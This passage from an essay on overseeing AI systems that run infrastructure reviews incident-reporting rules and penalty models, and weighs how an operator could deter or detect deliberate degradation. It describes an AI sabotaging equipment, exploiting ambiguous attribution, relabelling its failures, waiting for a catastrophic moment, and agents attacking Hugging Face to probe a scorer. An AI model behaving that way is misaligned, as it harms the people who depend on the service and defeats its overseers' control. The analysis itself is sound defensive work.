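Grid regulators in North America had trouble with reporting rules that depended on intent. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards, and one of them, CIP-001, required power companies to report sabotage. Companies found sabotage difficult to identify in real time, according to NERC's *Project 2009-01 Disturbance and Sabotage Reporting*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves the standards for the United States, had told NERC to define sabotage more closely, but NERC's drafting team dropped the word instead. In its notes in NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-004-2*, the team explained that telling sabotage from vandalism was "almost impossible" without law enforcement.

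The replacement, EOP-004, lists events and thresholds. Several grid operators objected that reporting an event afterwards does nothing for reliable operation. The commission disagreed in its order approving the standard, published in the Federal Register (2013), writing that patterns of simple events can lead to further analysis and help prevent worse ones. It added that companies only have to supply limited information and don't need to investigate before reporting.

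Version 4 of the standard, NERC's *EOP-004-4*, covers events such as:

- an emergency in which at least 300 MW of guaranteed customer demand drops off a large company's network for 15 minutes or more, without the company having cut it off deliberately (200 MW for smaller companies)
- the complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for 30 minutes or more

The company has 24 hours from recognising that an event has met a threshold, or until the end of the next business day if that is later.

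Some reporting still depends on intent, because a company must also report damage to its own facility from "actual or suspected intentional human action". Read literally, this excludes damage that an AI causes on its own initiative. The company would still have to report that damage if it crossed another reporting threshold, but a slow decline in standby equipment might never cross one.

Event thresholds also have to change as the equipment changes. *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), by Ontario's grid operator, IESO, explains that version 4 of the standard didn't adequately capture disturbances at plants that connect through inverters, such as solar farms. Version 5 adds a test for unexpected losses within 30 seconds of a disturbance. The federal commission had approved version 5 by late August, according to *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026).

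As adopted in 2022, the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires the organisations it covers to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. Where applicable, they must say whether they suspect unlawful or malicious acts. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report with the likely cause about a month after that.

An early suspicion can help authorities warn other users of the same software, and the bar for sharing it can be low because it commits nobody to a finding. Under event-based reporting, nobody can delay a report by arguing about the motive. An operator can get both benefits by reporting the event as soon as it meets the reporting threshold and stating any suspicion separately, with reasons. That statement should include any suspicion of the AI itself, because people may not mention it on a form that covers only human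 attackers.

### Penalties when results are noisy

Any rule based on results will sometimes punish a party that did nothing wrong. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled this problem in cartels, whose members agree to limit output but can't see what the others produce. They see only the market price, which may fall because somebody cheated or because demand was weak. In the model, the members start a temporary price war whenever the price drops below a trigger. This threat deters cheating, so the price wars result from weak demand. The members still have to fight them, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

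The same would be true of a rule that restricts the AI for a month after any alarm. Suppose the AI gains g by degrading the service during one test period and loses L if the operator restricts it. Degradation raises the chance of a restriction from the false alarm rate to the test's power, so it doesn't pay if:

(power − false alarm rate) × L ≥ g

If a test has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the penalty L must be at least 1.33g to deter deliberate degradation, where g is what the AI would gain from it. A well-behaved AI then loses 0.07g per test on average. If the degradation is so small that the test detects it only 10% of the time, L must be at least 20g, and the well-behaved AI loses an average of g per test. Deterrence with a weak test therefore imposes large losses on well-behaved AIs, so it is better to improve the test before increasing the penalty.

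Reviewing an AI's results over a longer period can make deliberate failures easier to distinguish from chance. The economist Roy Radner showed in the 1980s that judging an agent on its total results over a long period can deter shirking while rarely punishing honest effort, if the agent cares enough about the future. In the example network, chance alone causes about 36,500 failures a year, with a standard deviation of 190. An operator could allow three standard deviations, or 570 extra failures, which a well-behaved AI would exceed in only about one year in 740. Ten deliberate failures a day would add 3,650 a year, far more than the allowance. A daily review with the same three-standard-deviation margin would have to allow 30 extra failures, so ten deliberate ones would usually pass.

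Drift and errors in the baseline would increase the yearly allowance. The operator still needs fast alarms to protect the service. These alarms can trigger inspections, while penalties are based on the yearly total.

### When there are several suspects

Penalties deter less when the operator can't tell who deserves them. In a 2020 model by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, motivated by cyberattacks, a defender sees an imperfect signal of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others become less suspect, which gives them a reason to attack more too.

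Suppose a decline is equally likely to come from the controlling AI or from outside hackers, and the operator restricts the AI whenever the probability that it is responsible is above 40%. If the hackers become three times as active, that probability falls from 50% to 25%, and the operator doesn't restrict the AI. Under this rule, the AI is therefore less likely to be restricted for causing a decline when outside attacks are more frequent.

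Baliga and his co-authors also found that some improvements in attribution can backfire, such as detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify or pursuing too much certainty. If an operator refused to restrict the AI without 95% certainty that it had acted deliberately, an AI that could keep the evidence ambiguous would have little reason to behave well. This is another reason to keep the threshold for restricting the AI separate from the threshold for accusing it.

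### Whether an AI would respond

All three models assume players that know the rules, want some future outcome and change their behaviour to get it. This describes the vendor well, since it is a company that loses money when its payments shrink, but it may not describe the AI.

As with random audits, it isn't clear what an AI would count as a loss. Even if a restriction did count as one, a penalty next year would do little to deter a system that has no lasting memory or that a newer model will have replaced by then. Where training has ingrained the behaviour, the operator has to retrain the AI or take the decision away from it.

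The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were largely reacting to a check on their answers that METR believes didn't exist. That suggests an agent's beliefs about checks can influence what it does during a task, but not that it will behave well for a year to keep its permissions. The belief also encouraged misbehavior instead of deterring it, because the agents responded by trying to learn about the scorer. An AI that expects penalties for failures might similarly try to have those failures recorded as something else.

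The safest approach is therefore to treat deterrence as a possible bonus. A rule that takes backup maintenance away from the AI protects the backups even if the AI doesn't understand the rule.

### If the system is hostile

One objection to ignoring intent is that it leaves a hostile system in place. If the AI let a pump fail on purpose, it could neglect another after the first is replaced, or wait for a heatwave, when a failure would do much more damage. A company has to replace a mechanic it fires for either carelessness or sabotage, but after sabotage it also has to check everything else he worked on.

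Repairs also produce evidence. Suppose the operator fixes every known fault, and similar neglect appears on different equipment within six months. If this would happen in 80% of deliberate cases and 10% of ordinary ones, the likelihood ratio is 8. The new neglect would then raise the probability of deliberate degradation from 8.3% to 42%, well above the 20% threshold for replacing the AI. The operator can reach that threshold without proving a motive. It can also decide in advance that the AI will lose control of the affected equipment after a second unexplained decline, whatever the cause.

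That reply fails for an AI that waits, behaving well until one disastrous moment. The operator has no second decline to count, and a penalty afterwards doesn't help the people who lost their water. For harm of that size, the operator needs limits in place before there is any suspicion, such as valves that the AI can't open beyond a fixed point. The operator should also keep investigating intent after the service has recovered, because the answer determines whether the rest of the AI's work needs checking and whether a copy of the same model can safely take over.
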